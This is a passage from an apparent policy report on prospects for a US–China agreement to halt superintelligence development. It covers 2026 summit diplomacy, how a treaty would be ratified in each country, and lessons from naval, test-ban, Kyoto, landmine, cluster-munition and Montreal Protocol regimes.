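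The US and China both say they want a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Explaining the summit, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness means rejecting zero-sum competition and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was describing the whole relationship, not AI in particular. Applied to AI, his definition would rule out an agreement meant to preserve an American lead.

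### No brakes, but some guardrails

Before the September summit, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said China took the same position. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports these remarks alongside Xi's statement in Washington that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

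Trump was partly right about China. Beijing had not asked for a slowdown and had criticised the American companies that did. But Xi wanted more governance than Trump was offering, so "exactly where it is" did not describe Xi's position. After the summit, Trump repeated that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

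Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. He expected the two sides to warn each other about serious incidents and to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

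Testing before release could matter for a later treaty, because two governments that measure dangerous capabilities the same way can discuss where to set a limit. But exchanging methods does not require either government to act on the results. Bessent also said the United States had no illusions about its differences with China, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. He wanted to combine competition with responsible leadership.

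### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times. In its account of the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for the plan, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

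Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it" because it had some bad elements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The next day, back at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". He said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. At the time, technology outages were causing him political trouble at home and had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate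 them or how they would apply.

BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported a similar result on the day of the meeting in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. Officials cannot write rules for superintelligence without a definition, even if the two leaders can agree to guardrails without one.

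Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to global institutions rather than to every rule. He could reject a UN body and still make a private bargain with Xi. That reading favours those who advocate starting with a US–China agreement, since an open treaty is close to what Trump calls globalist regulation. But a guardrail could be anything from a hotline to a ban on large training runs, and nothing he has said suggests such a ban. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said at the same press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins".

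The newspaper also quoted Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, who thought Washington wanted both countries to manage the risks together while the United States kept its technological advantage. The United States tightened chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, which fits his view.

Bessent described a second result in a CNBC interview on 20 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

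It is also much less firmly established. Both governments included the 2024 commitment in their written accounts, but according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this one. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems. The Czech news site Volný, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asked what human involvement would mean in practice. A commander might have to confirm each strike, or might only approve the whole operation, which could leave AI to choose every target.

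Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that clear limits were necessary because commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said that China's army wanted AI partly to make decisions faster than its opponents. A rule that slows decisions would work against that aim, which is a reason to want more than a televised remark.

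It is unclear whether the "next exchange" promised for November was a separate round of talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) said the phrase appeared to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said this meeting was meant to advance the dialogue. If that meeting was the exchange, the leaders had an hour to cover AI, trade, Iran and Taiwan. Technical officials would need much longer to compare tests or define an incident.

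The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy. Even the easy subjects seem to move slowly. The leaders chartered the new Board of Trade in May, and it first met on 13 November, by video.

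### How Beijing answers proposals to slow down

Beijing rejected the American companies' calls for a slower pace, but it did not rule out limits agreed between governments, because neither government had proposed any. Chinese officials did not suggest limits of their own in their replies.

The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong has gone further, calling for the US and China to agree on shared terms for AI risks, including when developers should slow or halt training. The proposal is not government policy, but it addresses the right problem. If both governments used the same terms for the same warning signs, they could later attach duties to those terms. Choosing the signs would be difficult because each side would prefer ones that its own developers were unlikely to trigger first.

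China's position on nuclear weapons suggests how it might argue about AI limits. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times said that three-way nuclear negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic for now, because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. China has for many years given the same reason for staying out of nuclear arms limits.

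The comparison with AI is inexact because a ceiling on each training run would be the same for both countries, whereas a freeze on nuclear arsenals would preserve the gap between them. But the MIRI draft would also restrict work on better chips, so Beijing could argue that the treaty would make the American lead in compute permanent. It might ask for a larger share of chips before signing.

China may also prefer talks that set no limits because it wants to stall. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, told Head Topics that the Communist Party's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The same article reported that China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. If Beijing sees the AI dialogue mainly as a way to slow American chip controls, it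 could continue for years without approaching a limit on training.

The US government has also given China reasons for doubt. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was not trying to strangle China and was open to making "a deal of some kind", but that it insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. He spoke two weeks after the new chip rules, and Chinese officials might well have wondered which of these positions applied to AI.

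### What would make an agreement binding in the United States

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. The Senate approved New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and it has approved no comparable arms treaty since. A treaty to halt frontier AI would face opposition from some of the largest US companies and from senators who distrust China.

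Presidents can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties by making an executive agreement, which still binds the United States under international law. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers, and others on a law that Congress passes before or after the negotiation. Most American international agreements since the Second World War have been executive agreements.

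The best precedent for an AI limit may be the Interim Agreement that Richard Nixon signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and Congress approved it by a joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house. Nixon sought that approval because a 1961 law bars presidents from committing the country to limit its armaments except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. Whether a cap on private AI training would count as a limit on armaments is an open question.

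If an executive agreement rested on the president's authority alone, the next president could abandon it, as Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Barack Obama never submitted to the Senate. Such an agreement would also probably not give the government power to stop American companies from training models. Congress would have to pass a law to grant that power.

The need for a domestic law makes the treaty route even harder. Supporters would need 67 senators to approve the treaty and then, unless it was written to take direct effect, majorities in both houses to pass the law enforcing it. Congress could instead approve the agreement and provide for its enforcement in a single statute, which would usually need 60 senators to end debate and a majority of the House. This route needs seven fewer senators and no separate enforcement law, though a later Congress could repeal the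 statute by the same procedure.

Opinion is shifting among some members of Congress. After the Shenzhen meeting, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said these steps could not wait until 2027, VOA reported. The Republicans had just suffered setbacks in the midterm elections. A more sympathetic House would make it easier to pass a statute, but the House does not vote on consent to treaties.

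### What would make an agreement binding in China

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president carries out its decision. The committee has fewer than 200 members, usually meets every two months and needs a simple majority to approve a treaty. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve less important agreements itself. A treaty that shut down a major industry and admitted foreign inspectors would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee.

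This procedure is quick when the Communist Party's leaders want it to be. The committee voted to ratify the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, the same day that Xi and Obama formally joined it. By contrast, China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and later submitted it to the legislature, which has still not ratified it. The leaders, not the legislators, chose to wait, in part because the United States had not ratified it either.

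The Chinese decision would depend on a few people, above all Xi. Ratification would therefore be faster than in Washington, but the Americans would learn little from it about how long China meant to comply. A vote in the Standing Committee would not be evidence of broad support, as the votes of 67 senators are evidence that both American parties accept a treaty. American negotiators would therefore have more reason to insist on inspections.

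The difference also affects who should act first. If Xi signed and ratified within weeks, he could wait years for the Senate while critics at home asked why China had committed itself. He would be wiser to delay China's vote until the Senate had acted, as China appears to have done with the test ban. American senators might want proof that China was serious before they voted. A named-state condition would protect both governments while they waited, but it would not speed up either legislature.

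### The distance to a binding limit

Both governments now accept that they should talk about AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans in control. They are still in the early stages of MIRI's path to a treaty, because neither has publicly proposed negotiating limits on AI development.

In its statements, the Trump administration is further from accepting such a limit. It has rejected global governance since 2025 and describes AI as a race it intends to win. But Trump's position has changed quickly, from no mention of AI in the American account of the May summit to "joint guardrails" in November. He may value a personal deal with Xi more than consistency. A different president or Congress could change American policy again.

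China's statements sound closer to treaty language. It calls for international rules, and Xi has said repeatedly that humans must keep control of AI. If Beijing concluded that nobody could control a superintelligence, that principle would give it a reason to oppose building one. For now, it applies the principle to managing AI while developing it, and it seems unlikely to accept a limit that leaves the United States ahead. China would find a treaty easier to ratify than the United States would, but its public record gives little reason to think it would accept a halt sooner.

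An agreement on guardrails that only repeated the commitment to human control would change little. If the two governments instead agreed to notify each other before training runs above a certain size, they would have to choose a threshold, measure computing capacity in the same way and decide how to respond to unreported runs. They could make this a political commitment, which would not need approval from the US Senate or the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, though the US government might need Congress to require companies to disclose their plans.

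## How arms and climate treaties fared without major powers

A superintelligence treaty that started without a major power, or lost one later, would have precedents. Six earlier regimes limited warships, nuclear tests, greenhouse gases, landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and each lacked at least one important state for part of its existence.

| Regime | Parties | Major powers outside | Joined later? |
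|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties (1922 and 1930) | 5 in 1922 | Japan, after 1936 | No |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | More than 120 | France, China | No |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 192 | United States | No |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India | No |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | 112 | United States, Russia, China, India | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states | No |

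The last column gives little reason to hope that a treaty can start without a great power and bring it in later. France and China did eventually join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it let them keep their weapons. Supporters of a treaty that lacks a great power should therefore judge it mainly by what it would achieve without that power.

### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, two months after Kennedy's offer to pause atmospheric tests. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. But they kept testing underground, and more than two-thirds of the world's nuclear explosions took place after the treaty.

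The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average dose people received from fallout peaked in 1963 and had fallen by about 95 percent by the end of the century. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because the United States and the Soviet Union had finished their last atmospheric tests in 1962 and much of the radioactive material decays quickly. But both countries had also stopped testing in 1958 and resumed three years later, so the treaty may have kept them from resuming atmospheric tests again.

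France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France carried out more than 40 atmospheric tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, and China 22 at Lop Nur between 1964 and 1980. These tests harmed people who lived nearby, but they did not undo what the treaty had achieved. All French and Chinese atmospheric tests together released about 7 percent of the explosive energy of atmospheric testing worldwide.

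France and China both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France ignored the court's interim order not to spread fallout over their territory. In 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground, where they continued until 1996. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. France took 11 years after the treaty to follow its central rule and China took 17, and by then each could get most of what it wanted from underground tests. A government that gave up training frontier AI would have no equally good substitute, and by the MIRI estimate there would be only a couple of years to bring in the next capable state.

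### Emissions under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions limits for industrialised countries for 2008–2012 that together amounted to a cut of about 5 percent from 1990 levels. It would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 percent of those emissions and Russia for 17 percent.

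In 1997, before countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that limited the United States but not developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. To take effect, it needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, the remaining countries accounted for 64 percent, but only 47 percent without Russia, so Russia could decide whether the protocol took effect.

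Russia used this position to its advantage. In talks later in 2001, it got the other parties to nearly double the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said the same day that this would help with Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol in November, and it took effect in February 2005. Russia gave up almost nothing by ratifying, because its emissions had fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed and its target allowed it to return to the 1990 level.

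A 2016 study in the journal *Climate Policy* by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took part in the whole of the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, though nine had to use credits or allowances from elsewhere. Most of the amount by which these countries together beat their targets came from the economic collapse in the former communist states. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it would leave. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without targets, such as China. The United States had rejected a target of 7 percent below its 1990 level, and its emissions ended the period a few percent above that level.

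Countries that accept emissions limits may already be the ones most willing to cut, so simply comparing them with other countries could overstate the Kyoto Protocol's effect. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr addressed this by using membership of the International Criminal Court, which reflects a country's general willingness to join treaties but should have no direct effect on its emissions. They estimated that Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent. They found no reduction in the emissions caused by what people in those countries consumed, because the countries imported more carbon-intensive goods.

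Later studies compared each country or group with a combination of other countries whose emissions had previously followed a similar path. Nada Maamoun (2019) found that emissions were about 7 percent lower than they would have been without Kyoto. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found little evidence of any effect among the major emitters with targets. The effect on domestic emissions was probably small, and part of it came from moving production to countries without emissions limits.

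### Landmines

Advocates of a coalition without the great powers often cite the Mine Ban Treaty. In October 1996, after talks under UN consensus rules had produced only weak limits, Canada invited other governments to negotiate the treaty, and 122 countries signed it 14 months later. It now has 162 parties, about 82 percent of the world's states.

Most parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have done what they promised. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines that they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010.

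Researchers recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, about nine a day in 2013, and at least 19 a day in 2025, or 6,929 that year. Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. In Myanmar, the army and its opponents are still laying mines. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half as refugees returned to contaminated land, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

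The treaty's effect on outsiders is harder to establish. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* estimates that states outside the treaty held about 160 million mines in 1999 and may now hold fewer than 50 million. Nearly all of the estimated drop comes from one revised figure. The campaign once estimated China's stockpile at 110 million, but in 2014 China said it had fewer than five million. China may have destroyed some of the difference, but most of those mines may never have existed.

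Trade in mines is better evidence of the Mine Ban Treaty's influence on countries outside it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began its annual reports in 1999 and had not conclusively documented any transfer between states until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. At least nine countries outside the treaty had formally suspended exports, including China, Russia and the United States. But the American suspension dates from October 1992, five years before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty cannot have caused it. Public revulsion at mines may have led to both the suspension and the treaty.

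Bower, in *Norms without the great powers*, gives the mine ban treaty more credit, arguing that it created a social standard that changed the behaviour of outsiders, including the United States. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of his book, he finds that a number of outside states have partly adapted to the norm and support an eventual complete ban. American forces have barely used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had stopped producing them by 2025 without joining the treaty.

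American policy on landmines has kept changing. Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then sent mines to Ukraine, and the second Trump administration reversed the earlier limits in 2025, as Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports. Russia, which has laid mines across much of Ukraine, has moved further from the norm against them. In 2023 it became the first country to vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2024* (2024).

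The treaty has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus and said they needed more freedom to defend themselves. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter as many as all the parties together have destroyed. Ukraine could not legally withdraw during a war, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty does not allow suspension either.

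### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later act like landmines. Norway led the talks that produced the 2008 convention against them, on the same model as the mine ban. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which totaled 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. No country that ratified the convention has used cluster munitions since the convention was adopted (JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports both findings).

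The countries outside the convention had much larger stocks. In the mid-2000s the United States alone reported about 5.5 million cluster munitions with some 730 million bomblets, four times as many as the members have destroyed. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 percent more than the year before, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026).

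The United States used cluster munitions heavily in Iraq in 2003 but hardly at all afterwards, and its last manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and political obstacles to sales. But when Ukraine ran short of artillery shells in 2023, Washington began sending it cluster shells from its large remaining stocks, and it had announced at least seven such transfers by October 2024. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make new cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026).

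On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). It cited the threat from Russia, although it had said that it owned no cluster munitions. It was keeping the option to acquire them later, much as a state might leave an AI treaty before it had any plan to train a large model.

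The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, is an extreme case because none of its parties had nuclear weapons when they joined. One party, South Africa, had built six but dismantled them around 1990, long before the treaty existed. When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, and countries outside the treaty held all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads (UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026)). The parties have therefore destroyed no warheads under it.

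Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons say it works slowly, by making nuclear weapons seem less legitimate. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. But no nuclear-armed state has changed its forces because of the treaty, and its influence on their allies may have shrunk. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of its parties but not to the third, in March 2025. New START, which limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

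### The naval treaties and Japan's departure

Every leading naval power took part in the naval treaties from the start. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large warships that the United States had built or was building. He asked Britain and Japan to scrap another 36. The treaty that the three countries signed with France and Italy in February 1922 stayed close to this plan. It stopped most battleship construction for ten years and limited the total battleship tonnage each navy could keep, with Japan allowed 60 percent as much as the United States or Britain.

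The United States, Britain and Japan had reasons to cut their navies without a treaty. The US Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships it had ordered during the First World War, Britain was in debt, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its government's budget on its navy. But none of them would have wanted to stop while the others kept building. The Washington Naval Treaty made the cuts much easier to justify at home.

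Competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty had not limited. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan and extended the pause in battleship construction to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new caps. There were no inspections, and Japan and Italy built cruisers heavier than they admitted.

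Many Japanese officers had always resented the 60 percent ratio, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equal limits at a new conference and walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused. Japanese designers had meanwhile begun work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, compared with the old limit of 35,000.

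In 1936, the United States, Britain and France agreed to keep limits on the size of ships and guns, but added a clause that let them exceed those limits if a country outside the treaty did. In early 1938 they asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to answer. Within months they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons because they suspected Japan of exceeding 35,000, though they did not know what it was building.

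Of the six regimes, the interwar naval limits seem the closest to an AI treaty between great powers. Each navy cared mainly about its strength relative to the others, and the limits worked for about 14 years while all of them took part. Japan accepted a fixed disadvantage in 1922 because it could not afford a race, and wanted out once its leaders thought it could. If a treaty froze China's share of AI chips well below America's, Beijing might come to see it the same way.

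### When outsiders change their behaviour

A common explanation for these results is that stigma can influence countries outside a treaty when a weapon has limited military value, but not when their governments think it vital. The cases mostly fit. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but continued underground. The United States largely stopped using landmines, but kept an exception for Korea, where its commanders thought they needed them. The nuclear-armed states have ignored the ban on their most important weapons.

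This explanation becomes circular if the evidence for how much a government valued a weapon is whether it gave the weapon up. A fairer test is what its armed forces said beforehand. In 2022 Finland's armed forces said that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as critical. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces told Latvian television that far more efficient and modern weapons than landmines were available. That December his Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to leave the treaty. All three countries gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025.

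So military value cannot be the whole explanation. Politicians may leave a treaty to show resolve, or because they think the next war might be worse than their generals expect. Military value also doesn't explain why American forces hardly used cluster munitions for two decades, even though the Pentagon insisted throughout that they were useful. Outsiders may follow a norm while they give up little by doing so. When the threat grows or the shells run out, they stop following it, and so do some of the treaty's members.

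Research on treaties in general supports this modest view. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most require little more than the states would have done anyway. In a 2022 review in the journal *PNAS*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined 224 studies of treaties' effects. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance, and that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to help.

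The United States and China both expect frontier AI to bring wealth and military power, so stigma alone would probably do little to stop them from developing it unless their leaders came to believe that nobody could control it.

Stigma might work better on the people and companies that build AI. Textron could stop making cluster munitions because it had plenty of other products, as Google and Microsoft do. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it much harder to stop building frontier models because they depend on them for most of their income. Their researchers could leave for other work, but a treaty would need to deter nearly all of the qualified ones, because a few willing researchers could still staff a project.

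### Harms that add up and harms that one actor can cause

Landmines, fallout and greenhouse gases do harm that adds up. Each mine a country doesn't lay is one fewer for someone to step on, whatever other countries do. If states with 80 percent of the world's mines give them up, they prevent most of the harm, and the treaty succeeds even without the remaining states.

A superintelligence ban that stopped 80 percent of projects could still fail completely, because one project outside it might endanger everyone, including the ban's members. Scher and colleagues therefore want every capable state in their agreement.

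Supporters of a partial treaty can answer that it would still be worth having because fewer projects mean less risk. Suppose ten projects are trying to build superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If a treaty stopped eight of the projects, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

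The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the risks are independent. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods, two projects are about as dangerous as ten, as long as one of the two succeeds in building one. Someone who gave MIRI's view a 50 percent chance, and used the figures above otherwise, would put the total risk at about 83 percent with ten projects and 60 percent with two. The treaty would still reduce the risk, but by much less than in the original calculation.

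A treaty without every major power could still delay superintelligence. If the most advanced developers stopped, a country outside the treaty would have to make the remaining discoveries itself, and would probably take longer. Suppose each year of delay brought a 5 percent chance that this country joined or that researchers found a reliable way to control such systems. Three years of delay would then remove about 14 percent of the remaining risk. The benefit depends on members using the time for diplomacy or safety research, because delay alone would only postpone the danger.

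A partial treaty could also make the remaining projects more dangerous. The states most willing to join may be the ones with the most careful developers. A state outside the treaty might also hire researchers who lost their jobs because of it, much as factories without emissions limits gained business under Kyoto. In the example with ten independent projects, stopping eight would lower the total risk unless the chance of catastrophe from each of the other two rose from 10 percent to about 41 percent. An increase that large seems unlikely to come from a few extra researchers, but it is more plausible if the two are secret military projects racing each other.

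These figures count only accidents that would harm everyone. A government that gave up frontier AI while its rival continued would also have to fear what the rival might do with a system the rival could control. A similar fear led the United States, Britain and France to raise their battleship limit in 1938. It gives a state with no realistic chance of building superintelligence little reason to refuse a treaty, because staying out would not protect that state either. But the United States and China would have a strong reason to refuse, so it would be very hard to keep either of them in a treaty that left out the other.

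## Whether chip and trade restrictions can bring outsiders in

A state that stays out of a superintelligence treaty remains free to work on superintelligence while members stop. Members can penalize this choice by refusing to sell the state chips and closing their markets to its AI services. They can also offer money and technology to states that join. How well either approach works depends mostly on how much the outsider needs the members.

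### What outsiders would lose and members would gain

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow only members to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members normally could not sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to non-member states.

The draft also covers chips used in ordinary electronics. A member would need permission from the agreement's technical body to sell an outsider any chip made on a 28 nm or more advanced process. Manufacturers have used 28 nm since about 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in phones, laptops and many cars. Scher and colleagues don't specify how often the technical body should give permission, or whether the rule applies to finished products with chips inside. If the body applied the rule strictly, it would hurt most countries far more than losing AI chips would, because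 they all use phones and few train large models.

The draft is more lenient about cloud computing. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues suggest that if members needed to put more pressure on outsiders, they could end this access and stop them from using AI models over the internet. Renting chips to outsiders gives them less reason to build their own data centres, but also less reason to join.

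Members could not help anyone with prohibited research, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. MIRI adds in a later post that researchers should face possible arrest for such work even if they move to a country outside the agreement. It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Finally, it proposes banning imports of AI services developed in non-member countries, because companies there could otherwise undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring.

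In return, members could keep their AI chips under supervision and buy more from one another. Under MIRI's proposal, they would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and wealthier members would help poorer ones with technical advice and monitoring costs. But joining might not help a government build a chip industry. Even between members, sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from both the United States and China, because a country might join, build factories and then leave.

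MIRI expects an outsider's stock of chips to shrink as the chips wear out and become obsolete. This would take a while. If a tenth of them failed each year, 81 percent would still work after two years and 59 percent after five. Since the next developer might need only a couple of years to catch up, an embargo on new chips would do little to stop a state that already had enough chips. It would work much better against a state that had few when the treaty began.

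### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty that uses trade restrictions to get countries to join. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, aerosol sprays and electronics. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and taken over the production members gave up.

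Negotiators wrote Article 4 of the protocol to prevent this. The original text, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export them to non-members. Later amendments extended the export ban to all members.

Members also agreed to list products that contained the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. They would then consider restricting imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them. They had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and could not offer new subsidies or loans for those exports. They could exempt a non-member that proved it was obeying the treaty's limits.

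The amended protocol that UNEP publishes applies the same approach to chemicals added later. If a country has not accepted the limits on a new chemical, members treat that country as an outsider for that chemical, even if it belongs to the protocol. An AI treaty could use this rule to tighten its limits without waiting for every member to agree or letting those that have not agreed trade as before.

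The bans took effect in stages, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Members stopped importing the main CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stopped exporting to them in January 1993. The product list took effect in May 1992 and gave members a year to ban imports of goods such as refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners and aerosol sprays. From 1993, a member also had to count its exports to non-members as its own consumption, which gave it a reason to persuade its customers to join.

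Members of the Montreal Protocol never restricted goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them. A technical panel reported in 1993 that customs officers would find traces expensive or impossible to detect, and that a ban would do little for the ozone layer. An AI treaty would have the same problem. A government can block a foreign chatbot or stop a shipment of chips, but it can't easily tell whether a foreign company used a banned model to design a drug.

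The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, after the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and most of Western Europe had ratified it. Few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the members met in London in June 1990. China joined in 1991, and South Korea and India in 1992. By late 1997 there were 163 members, and the 24 countries still outside had a combined population of only about 120 million. Every UN member state has since joined.

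### How much the bans mattered

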